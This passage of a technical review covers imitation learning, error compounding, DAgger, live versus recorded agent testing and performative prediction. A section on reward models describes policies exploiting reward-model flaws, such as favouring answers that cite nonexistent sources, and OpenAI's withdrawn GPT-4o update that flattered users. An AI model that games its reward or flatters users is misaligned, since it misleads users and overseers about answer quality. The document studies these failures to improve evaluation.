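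The size of u depends on recoverability, meaning how soon the expert could get back to where it would have been without the mistake. Suppose a ten-minute drive produces 6,000 pictures, each picture taken off the center of the lane costs 1, and the policy gives the wrong command in one of every 1,000 situations it reaches, or six times in the drive. If a good driver could undo any of these mistakes within two seconds, u is about 20, and the policy is off center in at most 120 more pictures than the expert, or 2% of the drive. If a single wrong command can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and uTε is no better than T²ε. The bound on the extra cost is then 36,000, which is uninformative because the whole drive can cost at most 6,000.

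So two agents with the same error rate can differ greatly in how safe they are to use. If a coding agent breaks a test, it can restore the old file, but if it deletes the only copy of a customer database, even the best programmer couldn't recover the data.

### DAgger

Engineers who want a low error rate on the policy's own situations have to train on those situations, but they can't collect them until they have a policy. Ross and colleagues get around this by repetition, with a method they call DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

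1. The expert drives, and the engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives. For every situation it reaches, the expert notes the command they would have given, but the car follows the policy's command.
3. The engineers add these new pairs to all the earlier ones.
4. They train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

In early rounds the expert can take some of the steps, because a weak policy acting alone spends its time in situations that no later policy will visit. After the last round, Ross and colleagues keep the policy that did best in validation. They prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies does nearly as well in the situations it produces as the best single policy could do on all the collected data. The guarantee is therefore weak if no available policy can fit that data.

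Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart could fall off at any point. A human supplied the correct steering for each image. The policy was a linear function of the screen, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and adjusted the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images. Policies trained only on expert laps did not improve with more laps, because most laps were alike and gave no practice in recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes successive policies at random, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

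In *Super Mario Bros.* the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped before reaching obstacles, so its recordings contained no examples of how to get away from one. DAgger policies reached those positions during training and learned to get out. With DAgger, Mario covered an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average was 3,030 when the expert also made some of the moves during training, with its share halving each round.

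A test on handwritten words involved much less feedback, because the letter images were fixed and only the model's guess at the previous letter was fed back as input. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. One would expect a small gain when so little of the input depends on the model's earlier outputs.

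These were small experiments with simple policies, but the method has carried over to language models. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used it to train agents that fix software issues. Within each run, control switched at random between a larger teacher model and a small student, and the teacher labeled every turn. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best competing training method. That method also trained on situations that the student had reached, so the margins don't isolate the benefit of training on such situations. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a variant in which the teacher takes over at a random turn and continues from there.

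### Scoring runs instead of steps

A tester who can observe the cost directly doesn't need an expert or either theorem. The tester can simply run the agent many times from independently drawn starting points and average the total cost per run. Whole runs are independent if the tester resets the agent and its surroundings between them, so Hoeffding's bound applies again, with n now the number of runs.

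Scores on recorded steps can be too high or too low. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to brake whenever it has just been braking, because the previous action almost always predicts the current one. Suppose a driver switches between brake and accelerator once every five seconds. At ten frames a second, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action matches the recording 98% of the time. When the policy drives, it repeats its own previous action instead, so a car that starts with the brake on never moves.

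Recorded tests can also score an agent too low. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate websites and phone apps, where several actions may be right on a given screen but the recording contains only one. It finds that how well an agent in training matches the recorded steps only weakly predicts whether it will complete tasks. *UItron* (2025), a report on another such agent, notes that one wrong step fails the entire task in a recorded test, whereas an agent in a live test can recover. An agent that matches 95% of steps, with its errors spread at random, would pass only about 60% of ten-step tasks on a recording, even if it noticed and undid every error in real use. Because recorded scores can be too high or too low, no fixed correction will convert them into live scores.

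### What counts as interaction

The definition of interaction that Xuan and colleagues propose can also be used to decide when a test has to be live. It requires that the system work in a loop with something outside itself, such as a tool, a website, a user or another agent, and that its earlier behavior affect what it meets next in a way that matters to the judgment. Whether a live test is needed therefore depends on the claim being tested. Recorded screens are enough to test whether a model can pick the right button on a given screen, but testing whether it can book a trip requires letting it click through the booking itself.

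A system doesn't meet this definition just because it is called an agent. Xuan and colleagues exclude tool calls that are only hidden computation, such as a model using a calculator to work out its answer. They also exclude a model's reflection on its own reasoning, because nothing outside the model reacts.

Scripted dialogue, which the definition also rules out, doesn't show the tester how an assistant would deal with the situations it creates. Suppose a tester writes the user's messages in advance. The first asks for a restaurant table on Friday, and the second mentions that there will be six people. One assistant replies to the first message by asking how many people are coming, while another books a table for two at the wrong restaurant. Both then receive the same second message, so the sensible question gained nothing and the bad booking had no consequences.

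This criterion is narrower than Ross and Bagnell's. In a scripted dialogue, nothing outside the model responds to its answers, but those answers usually stay in its context, so it can build on an early error as in the lamp example. The T²ε argument can therefore apply to a test that Xuan and colleagues wouldn't call interactive.

If the tester writes the model's side of the conversation too, the history no longer depends on the model's own actions. *Experience Rot* (2026) measured the effect with six models, on tasks where a change since an earlier task had made the agent's experience out of date. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded 46% of the time. Agents given a hand-written history of it, in which the agent reads back the stored data to check it, succeeded 88% of the time. The agents given this history copied the check, with 84% reading back their first write, compared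 with 30% of those working from their own experience. When the written history left out the check, only 17% read back their first write and success fell to 58%. Scores on tests with such histories therefore depend heavily on the habits the tester writes into them.

### The price of a live trial

The main objection to testing an agent this way is practical. According to *X2Real* (2026), each trial of a physical robot needs someone to set up the scene, reset it afterwards, watch for danger and decide whether the robot succeeded. Few trials can run in parallel. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers who compare robot policies for handling objects typically run only 20 to 30 real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual range at 10 to 60 and notes that publications often don't report whether the comparison is statistically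 valid.

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a success rate measured over 20 runs a margin of error of 30 percentage points either way. Even 20 successes in 20 runs show only that a robot's true success rate is above 83.2%, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a shared system for testing robot policies, ran 180 physical trials per policy, ten for each of 18 tasks. The paper concludes that the cost of physical trials is now what limits progress.

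Better statistics help somewhat. *Physical AI* cites a method that lets testers stop as soon as the difference between two agents is clear, which reduces the number of trials by up to 32%. Testers can also start both agents from the same set-ups and compare the outcomes pair by pair. This recovers part of the advantage of fixed test sets, which give every model the same cases. Pairing helps less when the agents' paths soon diverge and chance has more effect on the outcome.

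Some trials are too dangerous to run, because testing how a car behaves at the edge of a cliff requires letting it drive there. DAgger also requires an expert to supply split-second steering commands that the car doesn't carry out, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings.

Live tests of software agents are usually safer because they can run on a sealed-off computer, but they are still hard to repeat. Xuan and colleagues list details that can change a score, including which tools the agent may use, how many retries it gets, how the tester resets the environment and which version of the environment is running. Two laboratories that report results on the same benchmark may therefore have tested different things. A simulator makes runs cheaper and more repeatable, but agents may learn to exploit its quirks. Xuan and colleagues think no single trade-off between realism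 and control suits every test, and they want testers to state which conditions of real use a simulator reproduces and which it leaves out.

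## The case that deployment changes the world being predicted

Even a live trial before release can miss how people will behave once a system is in general use. Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, wrote that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. He argued that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and therefore the outcome. He thought this applied to predictions about society in general, but not to predictions about nature.

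Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes two arguments from 1954 that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the argument about prices, and Herbert Simon made it about elections. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and her share falls by a quarter of a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would then get 57.5%, but a forecast of 58% would be correct.

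If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even though it affects the outcome. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome, between 0 and 1, that follows the forecast ŷ. At ŷ = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at ŷ = 1 it can't be above it. Since R is continuous, R(ŷ) − ŷ must be zero for some ŷ in [0, 1], and that forecast comes true. The pollster can't use this proof to find that forecast without knowing R.

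Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. The pollster's 60% forecast was correct as long as the pollster did not publish it. A held-out test scores a model's private predictions, because the outcomes were already settled when the model predicted them.

### A distribution for every model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when its makers deploy it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own deployment produces:

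$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

As with the car, the distribution depends on the model, but here other people's responses can change it too.

The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back. A stable model isn't necessarily optimal, though, because a different model would produce different data and might have a lower risk on it.

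Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which could represent a visitor to a video site. Suppose the site offers two kinds of video equally often, with X = 1 for one kind and X = −1 for the other. The model predicts that a visitor will finish a video with probability ½ + θX. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ measures how much more people like the first kind and ε measures how strongly their behavior follows the prediction. Their behavior might follow the prediction because the site displays a video more prominently when the model expects people to finish it. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2.

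Before deployment, visitors finish 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second. Engineers who fit the model to this data get θ = 0.2, which matches both rates exactly. Its squared loss, the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for finished, 0 for not), is 0.21, all of it due to chance. After deployment the rates become 74% and 26%. The predictions are now four points off, yet the loss falls to 0.194, because the visitors have become more predictable. In general:

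$$\text{loss on old data}=\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+\theta^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

If visitors reacted against the predictions, with ε = −0.2, the rates would become 66% and 34% and the loss would rise to 0.226. So the held-out score can overstate or understate the loss after deployment. The engineers can't determine which from the old data, because ε has no effect on it.

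Suppose ε is 0.2 again and the engineers retrain on what visitors now do. The new model has θ = 0.24, the next has 0.248, and later ones approach 0.25. At 0.25, the model predicts 75% and visitors finish 75%, so it is stable. But the model that performs best once deployed has θ = 0.333.

| Model | θ | Prediction for the first kind | Share that visitors finish in use | Loss on old data | Loss in use |
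|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old data | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Retrained once | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.212 | 0.189 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Best in use | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

On the old data, the four models rank in exactly the reverse of their order in deployment. This matters because defenders of fixed test sets can often still rely on the rankings when the scores don't hold after deployment.

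Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the reversal by splitting the performative risk in two. If φ is the model that produced the current data, then:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=R_{D(\phi)}(\theta)+\big[R_{D(\theta)}(\theta)-R_{D(\phi)}(\theta)\big]$$

They call it learning when a model reduces the first term, and steering when it reduces the term in brackets. The best model in the table learns badly, with a loss of 0.228 on the old data, but steering lowers its loss by 0.044. It overstates how much visitors will like the first kind of video, which pushes them towards that kind. A held-out test would not reveal this influence, and visitors might not want it.

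### Where retraining leads

In the video example, retraining at least settled down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it always does so under three conditions. The loss has to be strongly convex, which means that as a function of θ it curves upwards at least as sharply as a bowl of some curvature γ. It also has to be smooth, so that moving a data point slightly changes the slope of the loss by at most β times the distance moved. And the response has to be weak enough. They measure its strength by the smallest ε for which:

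$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

If two models are a distance δ apart, their data differ by at most εδ, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεδ. Because each loss has curvature of at least γ, the lowest points of the two losses are at most βεδ/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1 and retraining converges on a single stable model. For the video site the factor is 0.2, which is why the distance from 0.25 shrank from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

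Without these conditions, repeated retraining may never converge. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast θ is at least ½, and 1 otherwise, so retraining switches the forecast between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation service could alternate between roads in the same way if it sent all its drivers each day to whichever road had been empty the day before.

Retraining can converge to the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs such a case. In a version with simple numbers, deploying a model with parameter θ puts every data point at z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches zero. But the loss in use is −θ²/4, which is highest at zero. Each retrained model is therefore the best one for the latest data but does worse in use than the model it replaced.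 A team that tested only on last month's data wouldn't learn that other models would have done better.

### Applicants who know the formula

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank. They took the records of 18,357 real borrowers, 45% of whom had defaulted, and trained a model to predict default from ten features. They let the applicants change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans. Each simulated applicant weighs a lower predicted risk against the cost of changing. If that cost is the squared size of the change divided by 2ε, the best response is:

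$$x'=x-\varepsilon\theta$$

where x holds the applicant's original values for those three features and θ the model's weights on them. A larger ε means that changes are cheaper. Whether the applicant defaults stays the same, so the applicants improve only their appearance.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and never settled when ε was too large. Of the values tested, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε = 0.01, so its condition was stricter than this simulation needed. The experiment used data from real borrowers but simulated their responses, assuming that every applicant knew the model's weights and responded perfectly. Real applicants are unlikely to do this, so the experiment can't show how far off a real bank's test score would be.

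Economists associate this kind of gaming with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success. They point out that performative effects don't require gaming. Drivers leaving a concert can jam the road with the shortest predicted travel time just by taking it. A bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky makes default more likely, even if the applicant has never heard of the model.

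Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could deal with the effect of interest rates by predicting default separately for each rate. They consider gaming harder to fix, because it breaks the correlations the model learned from old records.

### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

The result from the 1950s required a continuous response to predictions, but institutions often use cut-offs. For instance, a school counselor might give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is possible even with such cut-offs.

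Accurate here means calibrated. Of the students the model gives a 70% chance of graduating, about 70% should graduate, and the same should hold within each group specified in advance. Perdomo's method issues a prediction, observes the outcome, adjusts the prediction rule and repeats. For each new case, the final predictor applies a randomly chosen rule from those used along the way. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n rounds. This holds however people respond to the predictions, provided that the predictions affect only the outcomes and not the features.

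This answers Morgenstern, but it doesn't rescue the held-out test, because every round requires a real prediction about a real person.

Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can be close to useless. Suppose an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a slightly higher figure will be almost perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time. The squared loss is 0.25, the worst possible in this world. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, for a loss of 0.01.

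Always forecasting 100% gives the same loss, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is a student dropping out, the two forecasts have opposite consequences, but a score based only on accuracy can't distinguish them, even when it is measured with the system in use.

### A measured effect on clicks

*Performative Power* (2022) draws on an observational study by Narayanan and Kalyanam of how an ad's position on a search results page affects clicks. Showing an ad in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average of 0.0233.

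A system that predicts clicks and gives the first slot to the ad with the highest prediction will cause some of the clicks it predicted, because people click more on ads in that slot. These clicks are logged with the rest. If engineers test the next model on this log without correcting for position, they will mistake part of the effect of the old model's ad placement for people's interest in the ad.

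The study measured the effect of position, which is one link in this loop, but not what happens over repeated rounds of prediction and retraining. Evidence on the full loop is harder to find. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected drift caused by a model. Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish model-caused drift from drift with other causes.

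Their own detector works like a controlled experiment. For some incoming cases, it replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, which it reverses at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. In simulations without this effect, the detector raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. It also has to give real people arbitrary predictions, which a bank or hospital could hardly justify. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing for the effect while people are still labeling the data, before anyone has trained a model.

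### Reward models

Chatbot training contains a faster version of this loop. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The engineers can test the reward model on held-out comparisons, just as they would test a spam filter on held-out emails. Then they train the chatbot's policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is like letting a loan applicant try out thousands of applications on the bank's formula. In the notation above, θ is the reward model and D(θ) is the distribution of answers from a policy trained to score highly on it.

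A small calculation shows how a nearly perfect held-out score can coexist with failure. Suppose the true quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly, with one exception. One answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, perhaps because it cites an impressive source that doesn't exist. On held-out pairs the reward model goes wrong only when exactly one of the two answers is of this kind, so it is right 99.8% of the time. Now let the policy write n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The expected true quality is:

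$$0.999^{\,n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The first factor is the chance that none of the n answers is worthless, and the second is the average quality of the best of n ordinary answers. Expected quality is 0.50 with one answer, rises to 0.94 with 30, and falls to 0.37 with 1,000, while the reward model's score rises throughout. The flaw had almost no effect on the held-out test result because it was rare there, but it became common when the reward model selected from many answers.

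Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized policies against the smaller models, the policies' scores from the large model first rose and then fell.

The problem has since affected ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. Among other changes, OpenAI had trained the update with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. It blamed a combination of changes, so the case doesn't isolate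 the effect of the new signal.

An obvious remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. This is the same retraining loop, but without the guarantee, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. In 2026, Trivedi and colleagues still described optimization against a frozen reward model as part of the dominant way of building AI systems. They cite an alternative by Shao and colleagues in which the grading criteria change along with the agent.

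### Static and dynamic tests

Trivedi and colleagues extend the criticism to evaluation in general. They define an evaluation as a distribution of interactions together with a rule for scoring them. An evaluation is static if the distribution is the same whatever policy is under test, and dynamic if the distribution depends on the policy because other actors adapt to it. They argue that the gap between test and use will persist even if testers add tasks, languages and kinds of user to a static evaluation, as long as these additions leave out the effect of the policy itself.

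The video site example supports them even if the tester makes an unusually good guess. Suppose the tester foresees that the model fitted to old data will shift the rates to 74% and 26%, and builds a new test set with those rates. That model then gets the correct score, 0.194. But the model with θ = 0.333 scores 0.201 on the same test set, although it would score 0.183 in use, so the tester still picks the wrong model. To compare the two fairly, the tester would need a separate test set for each.

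They also claim that a small optimization step that improves performance on historical data can reduce performance after deployment, because the more a system exploits a pattern in other people's behavior, the more reason those people have to change it. Their proof assumes that these adaptations hurt the system's performance and are strong enough to outweigh the direct gain. The claim therefore applies to opponents and competitors, such as spammers, but not to everyone who responds to a model. Visitors to the video site, for example, respond in a way that lowers the model's loss.

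One objection is that developers could predict the response to deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that someone who knew D(θ) well enough to simulate it could train a nearly optimal model without any contact with the real world. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that anyone can know it that well. The first large-scale release of a new kind of system has no precedent in the data, and people may also react to the attempt to predict them. This doubt seems right for a new general-purpose assistant but less convincing for the tenth version of a credit model, since the bank has records of how applicants responded to the previous nine.

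A dynamic test is also hard to build. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the tester has to decide how the other actors learn, how far they anticipate the system's reasoning about them, and what kind of equilibrium the test should measure. Scores must be comparable between runs and between systems. They find no existing method that meets all these requirements. Even red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, mostly happens in one round or in batches, so the attackers don't learn from one attempt to the next. If the simulated actors don't adapt as real people would, a dynamic test may predict how a system performs in real use no better than a static one.

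### When the response is small, slow or beside the point

Many systems provoke no response that matters to their task. For example, a program that reads old handwriting doesn't change the documents it reads. Trivedi and colleagues expect conventional methods to remain effective in narrow domains, and they grant that the gap may stay within bounds for weakly capable systems.

If deployment changes a share r of the cases and no others, and losses run from 0 to 1, the average loss can change by at most r. When 2% of cases change, the held-out score is off by at most two percentage points because of deployment, which is less than the sampling error of many tests. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove more general bounds that depend on a similar quantity, the share of people in a trial who respond to the predictions. They applied their work to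 records of German job seekers, for whom a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment can lead to a place in a training program. Their guarantee became weaker as the predictions sent more people to training, so an agency that uses predictions to change people's prospects learns less reliably what those prospects are.

The limit of r applies only to the average, so a response that involves a tiny share of all cases can still involve every case the system is meant to handle. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and a filter catches 90% of the fraud. If every fraudster learns to evade the filter, its overall accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though it no longer catches any fraud.

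A small trial can also underestimate the response. If a navigation service tests a new model on 1% of drivers, the side road it recommends stays clear, and the predicted travel times are accurate. When everyone gets the same advice, the road fills up. In the worst case of Rodemann and colleagues' analysis, predictions are likewise self-fulfilling in the sample but self-defeating in the population.

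If people respond slowly, regular testing on recent data can keep up with the changes in their behavior. The latest cases already reflect the response to the current model, and a slightly different successor should produce slightly different data, as long as small changes to the model don't cause abrupt changes in the response. Such testing works poorly for a first release or a major redesign. Trivedi and colleagues add that a company can change a model in days, while laws, skills and habits take weeks to years to adjust. People may still be adapting to a model the company has already replaced, so even last month's data would reflect a mixture of responses to several models.

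## Must small errors compound? What the theory shows

People who want agents tested live rely heavily on the T²ε bound. For years researchers attributed its quadratic growth in the horizon T to learning from recorded runs instead of querying an expert live. Foster and colleagues argue that much of this growth comes from measuring error one step at a time.

Suppose two policies each match the expert on 99% of steps in recorded runs of 100 steps. The scattered policy makes one mistake in every run. The bunched policy gets 99 runs in 100 entirely right and every step of the remaining run wrong. Since a policy's run matches the expert's until they first disagree, the bunched policy can go astray in only 1% of its runs, while the scattered policy may do so in all of them. Let ρ be the chance of at least one disagreement in a run. Then:

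$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho\le T\epsilon$$

The extra cost is at most 1 for the bunched policy and at most 100 for the scattered one. The T²ε bound gives 100 for both because it replaces ρ with its largest possible value, Tε.

For the same reason, ρ doesn't depend on whether the expert or the policy is in control, so a tester can measure it on the expert's records without letting the policy act.

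### Fitting whole runs

Foster and colleagues analyze behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and its loss on a recorded action a in situation s is ln(1/π(a|s)). The sum of these losses over a run is ln(1/P), where P is the probability that the policy would take every recorded action. A policy that gives each of 100 recorded actions a probability of 0.99 has only a 37% chance of reproducing the whole run.

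Suppose engineers have n recorded runs and choose among N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. Suppose also that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the lowest logarithmic loss satisfies:

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le 8T\,\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

The older analysis, which goes through the per-step error rate, gives a bound proportional to T² ln(N/δ)/n.

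The proof compares the distribution of the policy's runs with that of the expert's, using the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D^2=\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_{\pi^*}(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

Here τ ranges over all possible runs, and D² is zero if the two distributions are the same. Minimizing the logarithmic loss keeps D² below 2 ln(N/δ)/n. The horizon doesn't appear in this limit, because a run counts as one example however long it is. For a deterministic expert ρ is at most 4D², and multiplying by T gives the bound. (A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so a measure of the network's complexity takes the place of ln N.)

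None of this contradicts the T²ε theorem. If the number of runs stays fixed while the runs get longer, a policy trained this way can't keep making scattered mistakes at a constant rate. Its mistakes must become rarer or bunch together in a few runs.

Counting mistakes would give the same linear growth if training produced a deterministic policy that matched every recorded action, since that policy would also match every recorded run. But training usually leaves some error. A leftover error rate per step can make the growth quadratic in T again, whereas leftover logarithmic loss per run adds only an amount proportional to T.

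The linear bound also depends on shared parameters, meaning that the policy uses the same adjustable numbers at every step, as a language model does. If engineers instead fit a separate rule for each of the T steps, with N options for each rule, there are N^T possible policies. The logarithm of that number is T ln N, so the bound grows quadratically again. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that quadratic growth can be unavoidable in this setting, where DAgger's live queries do help.

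With shared parameters, no method that queries the expert live can improve on the linear bound for every policy class. Suppose, for example, that one run in n takes place entirely in fog, where the right actions are different. After n runs, there is about a 37% chance that the learner has never encountered fog, whether or not it could query an expert. If it then guesses wrong, it is wrong for all T steps of a foggy run, so an average loss proportional to T/n is unavoidable even if every mistake is easy to undo.

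Live queries can still greatly reduce the number of runs a learner needs on some tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but easy to make up for on the second. A learner that can query the expert live can ignore the first move and learn from a few runs how to make up for it, while a learner with only records has to imitate the first move and needs more runs the harder that move is to imitate.

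If the expert varies its actions at random, the bound worsens and becomes proportional to T√(ln N/n), so the number of runs needed for a given total cost grows with T². In general, live queries can't improve on that. The number of runs again grows linearly with T if no single action can change the eventual cost by much.

### A walking figure, an arcade game and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training neural networks to copy other neural networks. The copy had the same architecture as the expert, so the policy class contained the expert. They scaled rewards to keep the expert's total the same at every horizon. Under this scaling, the theory predicts no growth with the horizon.

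In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. The copy's shortfall from the expert hardly changed as runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, the shortfall shrank slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more data.

In the text experiment, a small language model had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. The copy's shortfall did grow with the length of the completion. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer strings need a more complicated expert. The size of the expert's weights, a rough measure of complexity, did grow with length. That fits the theory, but it also means that, under the theory, a transformer's shared parameters alone don't guarantee flat error for text.

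### When no candidate matches the expert

Outside such experiments, the policy class seldom contains the expert. A small model may be copying a large one, or a robot with one camera may be copying a person who also feels the weight of the object. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this case, known as misspecification. They ask how much further from the expert the trained policy ends up than the best candidate:

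$$D^2(\hat\pi)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi}D^2(\pi)+\text{sampling error}$$

For the logarithmic loss, C can grow in proportion to T, and more data doesn't prevent this. Suppose the best candidate's runs are at a Hellinger distance D of 0.01 from the expert's. If runs are scored from 0 to 1, the candidate's average score is then at most 0.01 below the expert's. At a horizon of 100, the trained model's D² can be about 100 times the best candidate's. Its D is then about 0.1, so the guarantee only limits the gap in average score to about 0.1.

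Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that fits the policy one step at a time can avoid a factor proportional to T in the worst case. In their example for this broader claim, the best candidate's D² is 2^−T, or about 10^−30 at 100 steps, so multiplying it by 100 does no practical harm. The result for the logarithmic loss doesn't depend on such tiny numbers.

The records contain enough information to avoid the loss. A method that compares candidate policies in pairs on entire runs keeps C constant, but it is too slow for large policy classes.

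Some experiments support blaming misspecification. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), policies learned from an expert that could observe more of the situation than they could. Error grew strongly with the horizon under behavior cloning and less under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little growth on similar tasks when the learned policy could represent the expert exactly.

Noise in the records can also break the linear bound. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who takes a stray action with probability η at each step, and a learner who wants to do as well as the expert would without the stray actions. The number of recorded runs needed can grow as (1 − η)^−T. With 10% noise and 100 steps, only about one run in 38,000 is free of stray actions. With live queries, the number grows only polynomially in T. This may help explain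 why language models often learn more from a teacher's feedback on their own answers than from copying the teacher's answers.

### Steering by degrees

A steering angle can take any value, so even an excellent policy will almost never match a driver's angle exactly, and ρ will be 1. Testers instead have to measure how far apart the two angles are, and small differences can grow.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs two worlds in which the expert's records look the same. Let x be a small sideways error and a be how strongly the policy corrects it. With one choice of the paper's constants, each step multiplies x by 1.2 + a in one world and by −0.95 + a in the other. The records contain no sideways errors, so the learner can't tell from them which world it is in or which a to use. The best compromise is a = −0.125.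 The size of x then grows by 7.5% a step in both worlds, or about 1,400-fold over 100 steps.

Both systems would be stable without any actions. In the system with the factor of 1.2, a second variable pulls x back. But the expert's recorded actions cancel that stabilizing effect, so a policy that copies them cancels it too.

Their general theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's records and produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if it has any, is the same in all situations. Even in stable systems, the loss in use can be about 1.05^T times the error on those records, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. In unstable systems the factor can be 2^T, whatever kind of policy the method produces. In a simulation of the stable case, the loss in use rose during training while the validation loss fell, and random steering did better than every learned policy.

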